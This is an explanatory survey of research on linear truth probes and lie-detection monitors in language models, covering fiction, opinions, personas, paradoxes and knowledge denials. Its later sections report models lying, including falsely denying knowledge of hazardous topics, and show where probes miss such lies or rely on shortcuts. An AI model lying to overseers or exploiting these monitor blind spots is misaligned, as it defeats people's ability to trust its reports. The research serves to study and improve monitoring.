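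Dies and colleagues also checked how familiar the statements were, using the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of the final name, such as the country or disease. These are the figures for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Kind of statement | City locations | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.104 |
| False | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.101 |
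| Fictional | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| Synthetic, spelled like real names | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Synthetic statements had the lowest values in every domain, as intended. But fictional medical statements were much closer to synthetic ones than to true ones, so calling them "familiar" is an overstatement. Fictional cities scored higher, perhaps because many are in real places such as Kansas. The measure also gave false statements nearly the same values as true ones, so it seems to reflect how predictable a name's tokens are rather than whether the model can recall the fact.

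To see which kinds of true statements lost their label, the researchers grouped the retractions by their activations and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, describe each group. Rare or archaic words such as "nard" and "rooftree" were a theme in 19 of the 21 models, and technical terms in 18. Other themes included nearly correct treatments, such as morphine for colic, and ambiguous city names such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. A model might have weak or mixed support for true statements of these kinds. The descriptions are better treated as hypotheses than as findings, since a language model proposed them from selected examples.

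The mean-difference probe remained unreliable in the revised study. Relabelling noise caused the probe to stop classifying as true 40% of true city statements, 54% of true medical statements and 79% of true word meanings. Among the meaningful statements, relabelling synthetic ones caused more of these retractions than relabelling fictional ones, the opposite of what the first version found with this type of probe.

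### Whether probes follow in-story truth

Most of these tests treat all fiction alike, but one condition relabelled only the statements that are correct within their story. "Smallville is located in Kansas" was relabelled as true, while "Smallville is located in Virginia" was not. If the truth direction already followed in-story truth, this should have disturbed the probe less than relabelling all fiction. In the current version, the retraction rates for in-story relabelling and for relabelling all fiction were, respectively, 1.8% and 2.2% for cities, 2.0% and 1.9% for medical treatments, and 4.9% and 5.1% for word meanings. These differences are small, and in-story relabelling also changed fewer labels, so the figures don't establish whether the truth direction follows in-story truth.

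Ying and colleagues tested this more directly. They built sets of true and false statements for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For each of the first four, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims and 600 false versions, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand.

The fictional claims concern well-known characters and plots. "Peter Pan can fly" counts as true and "Peter Pan cannot fly" as false. Other false claims change a detail, such as giving Captain America's real name as Tony Stark instead of Steve Rogers, or sending Marty McFly to the year 3000 instead of 1955. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting the word "not".

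The researchers presented each claim as an assistant's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact" and averaged the activations over the reply's tokens. In their main experiments, they trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of truth had an AUROC above 0.95 for all five kinds, including fiction. Probes trained on one kind also transferred well to the others, so a probe trained on facts about the real world could tell correct claims about a story from incorrect ones, and vice versa. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern.

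Negated sentences make this result more informative. "Peter Pan cannot fly" is arguably true of the real world, since Peter Pan does not exist, but the dataset labels it false because it contradicts the story. If probes tracked real-world truth, they would tend to rank negated sentences like this one above their affirmative versions, which is the wrong order under these labels.

The probe could be detecting whether a claim agrees with what the model recalls about a name, as in the toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues, so this result doesn't mean that the model treats fiction as fact. For example, the training text identifies Captain America as Steve Rogers, not Tony Stark. Facts and stories would then share a truth direction because the same comparison works for both. The claims concern very well-known fiction, so the result may not extend to obscure works, where a model might recall nothing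 to compare with the claim.

A high AUROC also doesn't show which label a probe would give a fictional claim. If a probe with a threshold of 0 scored correct fictional claims at −1 and incorrect ones at −3, it would rank every pair correctly but label all of them false. Predicting how a binary probe would label a sentence from a novel requires knowing where fictional claims fall relative to the threshold for ordinary facts.

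The transfer results are compatible with fiction occupying its own region. Suppose true and false claims about the real world lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and correct and incorrect claims about fiction lie at (1, 10) and (−1, 10). The first coordinate then separates correct claims from incorrect ones in both groups, and the second separates fiction from fact. A binary probe with weights (1, 0) would track whether a claim is true within its story, but its output would not show that the claim is about fiction. If models work roughly like this, such a probe would score "Gotham City is in New Jersey" as true because it is true in the comics, even though the real New Jersey has no such city.

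### What fictional and factual truth share

To explain why some probes transfer and others do not, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, but this gives equal weight to every direction in activation space. In their data, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 200 of the 8,192 available dimensions. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

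weighted cosine = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity compares the directions of two probes, weighted by how much the activations vary. For example, probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98. Both probes depend almost entirely on the first number, so they rank statements in nearly the same order.

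The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The fictional direction was close to the definitional, empirical and logical ones by the weighted cosine, although most pairs of directions looked unrelated by the ordinary cosine. Two truth directions at right angles can therefore separate true statements from false ones in almost the same way.

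Even so, the directions for fact and fiction are not identical. Ying and colleagues demonstrated this by removing directions from the activations one at a time. If u is a direction of length 1, the removal step is

new activation = h − (h · u)u

For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4), and a probe can no longer use the first number. The researchers trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction, and repeated the process with new probes. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups, including one made up of definitional, empirical and fictional truth. Afterwards, they could still find directions that accurately classified statements from one dataset, but most of these worked at close to chance on the others.

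In a related experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the linear information that predicted one kind of truth. Probes for that kind then did no better than chance, while newly trained probes for the other kinds still performed almost perfectly on their own data. Probes trained on one of the remaining kinds and tested on another did worse than before, more so for some pairs than others. The researchers infer that different kinds of truth have overlapping sets of directions, most of them shared by several kinds. A probe trained on facts can therefore work on fiction even if the model has more than one truth signal.

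These directions had little effect on the model's output. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one dataset increased the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the incorrect one. A direction shared by all the datasets reduced the difference by 0.07. The test used only factual questions, so it doesn't show whether a model uses a fictional truth direction when it writes about a story.

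### Story frames and long conversations

Dies and colleagues tested their probes on bare sentences, and Ying and colleagues placed fictional claims after a request for a fact. Users more often meet fiction inside a story or after asking the model to play a part. An explicit frame can change what a sentence claims. "In the Batman comics, Gotham City is in New Jersey" is an ordinary, checkable claim about published books. Without the first four words, a reader has to infer from context that the claim is about the comics.

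Ying and colleagues tested one such frame by putting true and false statements about the real world after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." False statements are what the user asked for in this context, so they labelled these honest and true statements lies. On these labels, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1.

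Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on the pretend statements. Their scores matched neither standard, even though the statements were plain facts and falsehoods. A one-sentence instruction disrupted a signal that transferred well between facts and fiction. Probes trained on the pretend statements scored about 0.28 on the ordinary datasets, so they tended to rank true statements below false ones.

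A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on both the framed and unframed statements. The activations therefore still contained usable information about truth under the instruction, but the ordinary probes had learned directions that did not capture it. Ying and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Long and colleagues, which found that when a model is told to deceive, probes' predictions match the output it was instructed to give and not the facts. A request for a fairy tale may have a different effect from an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

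The preceding text can affect whether a model represents a statement as true, even without an instruction to pretend. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes truth directions as "context sensitive" in its subtitle. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa.

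Such a reversal has at least two possible explanations. The model may assess the statement differently because it treats the conversation as evidence or as the setting of a story. Or its assessment may be the same, but represented along a different direction, which the original probe does not measure.

Suppose a truth probe scores "Riga is in Latvia" at 0.9 at the start of a long piece of collaborative fiction and 0.2 at the end. The probe may have stopped working, or the model may be following the story. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a new probe on activations from late in the conversation, using statements whose truth the conversation does not affect. If the new probe still separated true statements from false ones but its direction had moved, the low score would be a fault of the old probe. If both probes still classified unrelated facts correctly and only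 the scores for statements about the story's setting had changed, the model would more plausibly be following the story.

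## Opinions, moral claims and sentences with no settled truth value

A reader can look up Gotham City's location in a comic, but no text can settle whether Mozart is better than Haydn. A truth probe still gives "Mozart is better than Haydn" a score, which could mean several things.

### What the score of an opinion could mean

| What the probe could be measuring | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
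| Agreement with most training text | Scores follow how common each view is in the text, even where the model itself gives the opposite answer |
| The model's own stance | Scores follow the answer the model consistently gives, and change when fine-tuning changes that answer |
| Likelihood of the wording | Scores follow the probability of the words, so an unusual paraphrase scores lower than a familiar phrase with the same meaning |
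| Nothing stable | Scores change with irrelevant context, or differ between probes that are equally accurate on facts |

A probe's score for "Mozart is better than Haydn" could reflect the model's own stance, what it has learned about critics' opinions, or how likely the wording is. These explanations often predict the same score. If most critics prefer Mozart, a model trained on their writing will probably prefer him too, and will also assign the sentence a higher probability than its reverse. To separate the explanations, researchers could fine-tune a model until it consistently prefers Haydn, without changing what it has learned about the critics. If the score then fell from 0.8 to 0.2, it would seem to reflect the model's stance. If the score stayed at 0.8, it would more likely reflect the critics' opinions or the wording. Testing an unusual paraphrase, such as "Of the two, Haydn is the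 lesser composer", could help distinguish between those two.

Scoring the reversed sentence is also a useful coherence check. High scores for both versions would rule out a consistent stance, but low scores for both might only mean that the model rates the composers equally.

Truth-probe scores can be unstable even for claims with a definite answer. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested probes on hypotheses placed after sentences that supported or contradicted them, and found that the scores can also shift with context that should not affect the truth. It is unclear whether anyone has run a truth probe on matters of taste, so the closest evidence comes from moral and political claims.

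### Moral verdicts

Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of truth, including ethical truth. For the ethical kind, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. They presented each description as a user's message, followed by the reply "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong."

In this format, the label presumably applies to the verdict, not the action. After "I told the jury the correct information", the reply "This is not wrong" would be true and "This is wrong" would be false. After a description of lying to the jury, the labels would be reversed. If both replies are equally common after good and bad actions, a probe can't succeed just by detecting bad behaviour or the word "not".

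Probes transferred well between factual statements and moral verdicts. For example, a probe trained on statements such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" could usually rank correct verdicts above incorrect ones.

A probe's transfer between factual and moral statements doesn't show that the model treats moral claims as facts. People generally agree that the actions labelled ethical are ethical, so the correct verdict is also the popular one and the one a chat model would probably give. The same is true of basic facts. A probe that detected whether most people would accept a reply would give high scores both to "Paris is the capital of France" and to "This is wrong" after a description of theft, so it would transfer almost perfectly whatever the model represents about the nature of morality.

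As with fiction, moral verdicts could also occupy their own region of activation space and still share a truth direction with facts.

The way people talk about morality adds to the difficulty. Some philosophers think that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, but even they call moral claims right or wrong and draw logical conclusions from them. A model trained on human writing would learn this usage whichever philosophical view is correct. Harder test cases would be more informative, especially moral questions on which the model's answer differs from the majority view, tested alongside popular misconceptions about facts.

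### Political perspective

Researchers can also study contested claims through political text, because they can often tell which side a speaker is on. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites evidence that political perspective corresponds to roughly linear directions in activation space.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes one such direction in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It uses logistic regression probes trained to distinguish Republican from Democratic authors of 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the AUROC was 0.935, and the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) instead derives its directions mainly from pairs of contrasting left-wing and right-wing statements.

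These probes detect political slant, not truth. The Congress data labels each tweet by its author's party, so the probe could work well even in a model that represented neither party's statements as truer. Comparing its scores with those of a truth probe would show whether one party's statements systematically receive higher truth scores.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, applied truth probes to contested claims directly. Their main model was also the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the probes without any persona, using uncontroversial statements:

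- For truth, they used 9,192 statements in matched pairs, based on Wikipedia articles. In one pair, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* is either science fiction or a romantic comedy.
- For morality, they used 8,000 first-person actions in matched pairs, such as honestly reporting an illness to a supervisor or lying about one.

They then tested the probes on 360 contested claims about topics such as election integrity and climate change, and on 300 contested actions related to issues such as abortion and gun ownership. They kept the probes the same and either instructed the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, or gave it no such instruction.

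With no persona, a linear probe gave claims that liberals usually endorse a median probability of 86% of being true. This rose to 98% under the liberal persona and fell well below 50% under the conservative one. Two other types of probe showed the same fall. For actions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of being acceptable was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

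The personas had much less effect on uncontroversial statements. Without a persona, truth probes classified 94–99% of new ones correctly. The only marked drop was from 97% to 88%, for one type of probe under the conservative persona. A developer who checked a probe only on ordinary facts could therefore miss the problem.

These results fit the stance explanation better than the idea that a probe measures agreement with most training text, because changing the prompt does not change the training text. The model's answers also fit the stance explanation. Without a persona it tended to endorse liberal positions, and even with a conservative persona it rarely denied climate change. Many conservative claims also kept a low truth score under that persona.

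However, the probes may have partly measured how likely the wording was. A conservative persona makes conservative text more likely, which would shift such a probe in the same direction. The probes also read the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies, so they may have detected whether the model was about to agree. That would be a temporary stance taken for a role, which may differ from the model's default belief.

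Many of the contested "truth" statements are factual claims that evidence can settle, not opinions. One example is "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election", which people disagree about along party lines. The contested actions are closer to opinions. The groupings are based on predictions by a language model, GPT-5-mini, of which side would endorse each item, not on survey results.

Kozlowski and colleagues link the shifts to a wider change in the model's activations. For 9,493 common words, they measured each word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "good" and "bad". Without a persona, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words on the liberal side tended towards "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as did words on the conservative side under the conservative persona (0.79). A persona may therefore change a fixed probe's score for an identically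 worded statement by moving the statement's activation.

### Claims about the future

"It will rain in Riga on 1 March 2040" is unsettled in a different way, because people will eventually be able to check it. Philosophers have disputed since Aristotle whether such claims are already true or false. For a language model, the date its training text ends may matter more than today's date.

Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2025. Meteorologists have records of a storm in Riga in September 2025, but the model has no more information about it than about a storm in 2040. A probe that separates events before June 2025 from later ones may be detecting whether the model recalls them, or it may be relying on dates or words such as "will". A better test would remove these clues, state the current date in the prompt, and compare events after June 2025 that have already happened with events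 that are still to come. Only a difference between these two groups would suggest that the model represents future events differently from past events it has no information about.

A claim about the future can also have strong support. Under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, "The sun will rise in Riga on 1 March 2040" would be true for most models. If it rains on 40% of March days in Riga, support for the claim that it will rain there that day would be about 0.4, and support for its negation about 0.6. With both thresholds at 0.8, the claim would be neither true nor false for the model, yet 0.4 would be a sensible forecast. A three-way probe that reported only "neither" would lose that forecast.

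### Contradictions and paradoxes

Some sentences remain unsettled however much evidence anyone collects. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied how Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, handles several kinds of them. Lee started from 17 philosophical cases and wrote five prompts for each: an original statement, three rewordings and a similar but coherent control. The resulting 85 prompts had four labels:

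| Label | Number of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 17 | "A square is drawn inside a circle." |
| Contradiction | 24 | An object that is entirely red and not red at the same time |
| Paradox | 32 | "This sentence is false." |
| Underdetermined | 12 | A ship that is supposedly still the same ship after every plank has been replaced |

These labels cover sentences that differ in whether and why they lack a settled truth value. In standard logic a contradiction is false, so a truth probe that labels it false is correct. "This sentence is false" cannot consistently be labeled true or false. The answer to the ship of Theseus puzzle depends on what one means by "the same ship".

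The model chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts (55.3%). It labelled 58 prompts as paradoxes, including 31 of the 32 actual paradoxes, half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. When Lee combined the three problematic labels into one, accuracy rose to 82.4%, but a model that never answered "coherent" would have scored 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, was only 0.67, because the model correctly classified 92.6% of the problematic prompts but 41.2% of the coherent ones.

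Linear probes did better than the model's own answers. Lee trained one at each layer on the last token of the prompt, and kept all five versions of a case in the same data split so that no probe was trained on a reworded test case. The probes' balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 before the first layer to 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the length or the words of a statement reached at most 0.54.

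The four labels did not form separate clusters when Lee plotted the activations in two dimensions. At layer 12, the plot mostly showed differences in the length of the activation vectors. Such plots can miss directions useful for classification, but the result gives no sign of a distinct region for paradoxes. A sparse autoencoder produced only tentative candidate features. One was active only for paradoxes, but for just three of them (9%).

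The most serious limitation is that the coherent prompts and the controls were the same set, so a probe might detect something about how Lee wrote the controls instead of coherence. The word-based classifiers make simple cues a less likely explanation but can't rule out subtler ones. At least one control is also questionable, because "The previous sentence is false" appears without a previous sentence. The prompts asked the model to classify each statement and named all four labels, so the activations may differ from those produced during ordinary reading.

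Lee concludes that the results do not establish a single concept of impossibility in the model. The probes learned to separate coherent statements from problematic ones, not true from false, so the study does not show how a truth probe would score a contradiction or a paradox.

Sentences about the probe itself pose a further problem. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma gives the example "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe labels this sentence false, the sentence is true, and if the probe labels it true, the sentence is false, so the label is wrong either way. Therefore, no probe can correctly label every sentence in a language that can describe the probe's output.

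Allowing truth scores between 0 and 1 resolves some self-referential paradoxes but not others. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, it should also have the score 1 − x, so x = 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false. An ordinary probe has no way to solve for these scores, since it only compares an activation with its training examples.

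Jansma tried this on a small Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly and scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, but its scores for liar-type sentences were erratic. Jansma calls the test a toy example. The argument rules out a perfect truth probe, but not one that works well on ordinary statements.

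## What this means for flagging lies

Guesses, stories and honest mistakes can all produce a "false" reading from a truth probe, so a monitor that flags lies also has to establish what the model believed.

The table below applies the definition of a lie to seven kinds of answer. The evidence on false claims of ignorance comes from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which tested lie detection probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model.

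| Case | Example | Is it a lie? | Probable result from a binary probe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | A model that knows Riga is in Latvia says it is in Estonia | Yes | Usually false, if the lie resembles ones on which the probe works | Bürger and colleagues classified 94% of lies in role-play scenarios correctly; Cooney found much weaker results for models trained to lie |
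| Confabulation | A model invents a country for a town it has never encountered | No, because it has no contrary belief | True or false, without a consistent pattern | In Llama 3 8B, most statements about invented cities scored within the ranges for true or false |
| Honest error | A model consistently says that Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Often true | Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on strong associations resemble correct answers |
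| Fiction on request | A user asks for a story set in Gotham City, New Jersey | No, in the ordinary sense | Unclear, though claims that fit a well-known story tend to score higher than claims that contradict it | Ying and colleagues found this ranking, but an instruction to pretend disrupted their probes |
| Role-play | A model playing a flat-earther denies that the Earth is round | Disputed | Depends on the probe and the prompt | Earlier probes had AUROCs from 0.33 to 0.90 in a test by von Klinski and colleagues |
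| Opinion | "Mozart is better than Haydn" | Only if the model consistently holds the opposite view | Changes with the persona | Kozlowski and colleagues found such changes for contested claims |
| False claim not to know | A model that knows an answer says "I do not know the answer" | Yes | No alarm | Six probes tested by Moustafa and colleagues ranked most of these lies as more honest than honest answers |

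A model is clearly lying only when it misstates a fact it knows or falsely claims not to know something. Probes often miss the second kind of lie. Some of the evidence is indirect, because many of these experiments used statements researchers wrote rather than answers a model gave to a user.

### How guesses swamp the alarms

Lies are probably rare among the answers a model gives in everyday use, so a probe can catch most of them and still produce mainly false alarms. In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, 1,000 are guesses about unfamiliar things and 8,900 are ordinary answers. A probe flags 90 of the lies, 400 of the guesses (40%) and 89 of the ordinary answers (1%). Only 90 of the 579 flagged answers (16%) are lies.

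A filter that removed 90% of the flagged guesses and no lies would leave 219 alarms, of which 41% would be lies. But some lies are also about unfamiliar things. If a prompt tells a model that an invented company is about to announce a merger, the model can lie about the merger even though the company's name never appeared in its training data. A filter that looks for unfamiliar names could remove the alarm for that lie along with the guesses.

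Suppose 30 of the 90 detected lies are of this kind, and the filter removes 27 of them. Lies then make up 33% of alarms, still twice the original share, but the monitor now catches only 63% of all lies.

| Filter | Lies flagged | Guesses flagged | Ordinary answers flagged | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 400 | 89 | 16% |
| Removes 360 guesses | 90 | 40 | 89 | 41% |
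| Removes 360 guesses and 27 lies | 63 | 40 | 89 | 33% |
| Removes 360 guesses and 66 lies | 24 | 40 | 89 | 16% |

In the last row, the filter discards most of the detected lies, but the share of alarms that are lies is the same as without a filter. A developer who measured only that share would not notice the loss.

The 1% rate for ordinary answers reflects common practice. Cooney, for example, sets the thresholds of most detectors so that they flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. This limits false alarms on those answers but not on guesses, which tests of lie detectors often leave out. Cooney, in the tests with prompted lies, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This is a sensible way to ensure that a false answer is a lie, but their results don't show how often a detector would flag a guess.

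### Testing probes on role-play

To find out whether probes flag falsehoods that a model tells in character, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts:

- five from the present-day world, such as a flat-earther, an astrologer and a conspiracy theorist
- five from fiction, including a wizard from *Harry Potter*, a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek* and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*
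- five from history, such as a medieval physician and an astronomer who believes that the Sun orbits the Earth.

The prompts describe the model's persona without specifying its answers. One is just "You are a staunch flat-earther." Each of the three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and clearly incorrectly in character. Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers, and the first author then checked them by hand.

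In the simplest test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Only the false answers follow a persona prompt, so a probe can succeed just by detecting that prompt. The shared-persona test removes this shortcut by placing both the true and false answers after the persona prompt. For instance, after the conspiracy theorist's prompt, a probe has to rank the statement that the Moon landing was real above the statement that the government filmed it on a set.

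Von Klinski and colleagues also built three sets of examples to check whether probes measure something that usually accompanies truth:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains a game that rewards wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one (200 examples).
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves the model free to disagree (200 examples).
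- Compliance: the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it (400 examples).

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, a version of one of them that the researchers adapted to chat, and their new probe. The first column describes each probe's training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
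|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
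| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most earlier probes did well when each answer followed its own prompt, but several did much worse when both answers followed the same persona's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, but it scored 0.99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt. So giving the model an answer it would not have written after the prompt does not by itself explain the drop.

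Compliance was the most common problem for the earlier probes. Only one scored above 0.5 on the compliance test, and it ranked answers backwards in two of the other four tests. The probes may also have used likelihood as a shortcut, because true answers were more probable than false ones in 83% of pairs with the original prompts.

### Training a probe to ignore obedience

The new probe is also linear, and von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The training data includes affirmative and negated statements, as well as questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, such as an instruction always to say "No" followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The replies include both "Yes" and "No", and each is labelled according to the facts. Because the obedient answer is false in these examples, the probe cannot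 use obedience as a substitute for truth.

The choice of token from which researchers take the activation also matters. The original facts probe used the last token of a statement. Using the marker that ends the reply instead raised its shared-persona score from 0.61 to 0.90. Chat formatting changed little, and the conflicting instructions then raised the score to 0.98. They also raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00, largely because the training data contained the same kind of conflict as the test.

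The new probe's shared-persona scores on the other models, 0.90 for Gemma 3 and 0.99 for Gemma 4, are better evidence that the method works. On Gemma 3, though, the probe trained on paired replies scored higher under a shared persona, at 0.93. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.17 under a shared persona, so there are probably other shortcuts that nobody has identified.

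The new probe did worst on fictional personas in all three models. Its lowest score was 0.69, for the *Harry Potter* wizard on Gemma 3 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may entangle facts about detailed fictional worlds with facts about the real one. This would fit Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes often transfer between real facts and what is true within a story.

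All these scores measure ranking, so they don't show how many false alarms the new probe would raise at a fixed threshold. The study also used only single questions and answers, but a model may drift into a persona over a long conversation.

### Whether a falsehood in character is a lie

Von Klinski and colleagues count all the false answers a model gives in character as lies, because they contradict the model's default belief. They concede that these answers are "not clear examples of deception", but include them for safety reasons, since a user receives the same incorrect information whatever the cause. If a company gives a health chatbot the role of a medieval physician, a user who doesn't know this could follow dangerous advice about a fever.

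The opposing view is that fiction on request deceives no one, because someone who asks for a flat-earther's speech knows that the model is performing. Cooney notes that lying, in everyday usage, typically requires an intent to deceive. Flagging fiction would also add false alarms. If the invented example contained another 500 answers that were requested stories, and the probe flagged half of them, the share of alarms that are lies would fall from 16% to 11%.

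The better definition depends on the monitor's purpose. The default-belief definition suits a monitor meant to catch false information reaching people who might rely on it. A monitor for deception also has to account for whether the reader knows about the role. A truth probe does not measure that knowledge, which depends on who wrote the prompt and who sees the answer.

A model might also come to believe what its character says, and its false statements would then be honest errors. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. They chose false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged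 1.

Prompting a model to adopt a persona changed what it said but had little effect on these scores. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised them by only 0.05. More intensive character training raised them by 0.12. After that training, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the lighter fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned caused the largest change, raising the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Such a model may be closer to believing its false claims than one that is only playing a role. But the result doesn't show how a probe would score the model's own answers, because Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message.

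These findings are consistent with the high scores of von Klinski's new probe. Both suggest that the model's default belief remains largely readable under a prompted persona, and that many older probes fail because they measure something other than that belief. But this evidence comes from clear factual questions, and Kozlowski and colleagues found large shifts for politically contested claims.

### Lying about one's own knowledge

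Liars' Bench, a benchmark released by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers produced by four models. In one of its seven datasets, a model receives a multiple-choice question about a hazardous topic in biology or computer security and must say only whether it knows the answer. If it denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know, the denial counts as a lie.

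Moustafa and colleagues tested six probes trained on other kinds of lies. About two-thirds of the way through Mistral's layers, the probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset. They flagged at most 2% of the lies at the standard cut-off of 0.5. A probe trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half scored 0.95.

When a model says it does not know something, flagging a lie requires measuring whether the model has the knowledge it denies, not whether a claim about the subject is true. Suppose a user asks a model whether it knows the capital of Latvia and whether it knows the exact number of trees in Riga. If it replies "I do not know the answer" both times, the first reply is probably a lie and the second is honest, though the words are identical and neither reply makes a claim about Latvia or Riga. A probe trained on sentences about cities has no examples of this difference.

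A probe trained on this dataset may not measure hidden knowledge either. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that 125 of the 139 lies told by Llama 3.3 70B were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flagged every denial would therefore have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Cooney also reports label noise in the benchmark's harm-pressure data.

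### Adding a knowledge direction

To separate hidden knowledge from wording, Al Zami and colleagues combined two directions, neither of which required labelled lies. For the persona direction, a model played deceptive roles, such as an expert who denies having expertise, and honest ones, such as a novice who admits ignorance. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated:

persona direction = (mean of 12 deceptive roles) − (mean of 13 honest roles)

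For the knowledge direction, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply after every question, once in each of two wordings, and calculated:

knowledge direction = (mean after answerable questions) − (mean after unanswerable questions)

The denials were identical in both groups, so their wording could not have produced the difference. The combined detector divides the score from each direction by its standard deviation on ordinary answers, then adds the two results.

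The most informative test compared lies and honest denials that used the same words. On Llama, every reply was exactly "I do not know the answer." The lies and honest denials followed different questions, so a direction might separate them by chance. To account for this, the researchers also scored 1,000 random directions. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

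| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction exceeded the limit clearly on two models and narrowly on Qwen. Gemma's test included only 34 lies, so its result is weak evidence. The persona directions responded mostly to the wording of denials, which was the same for lies and honest answers in this test.

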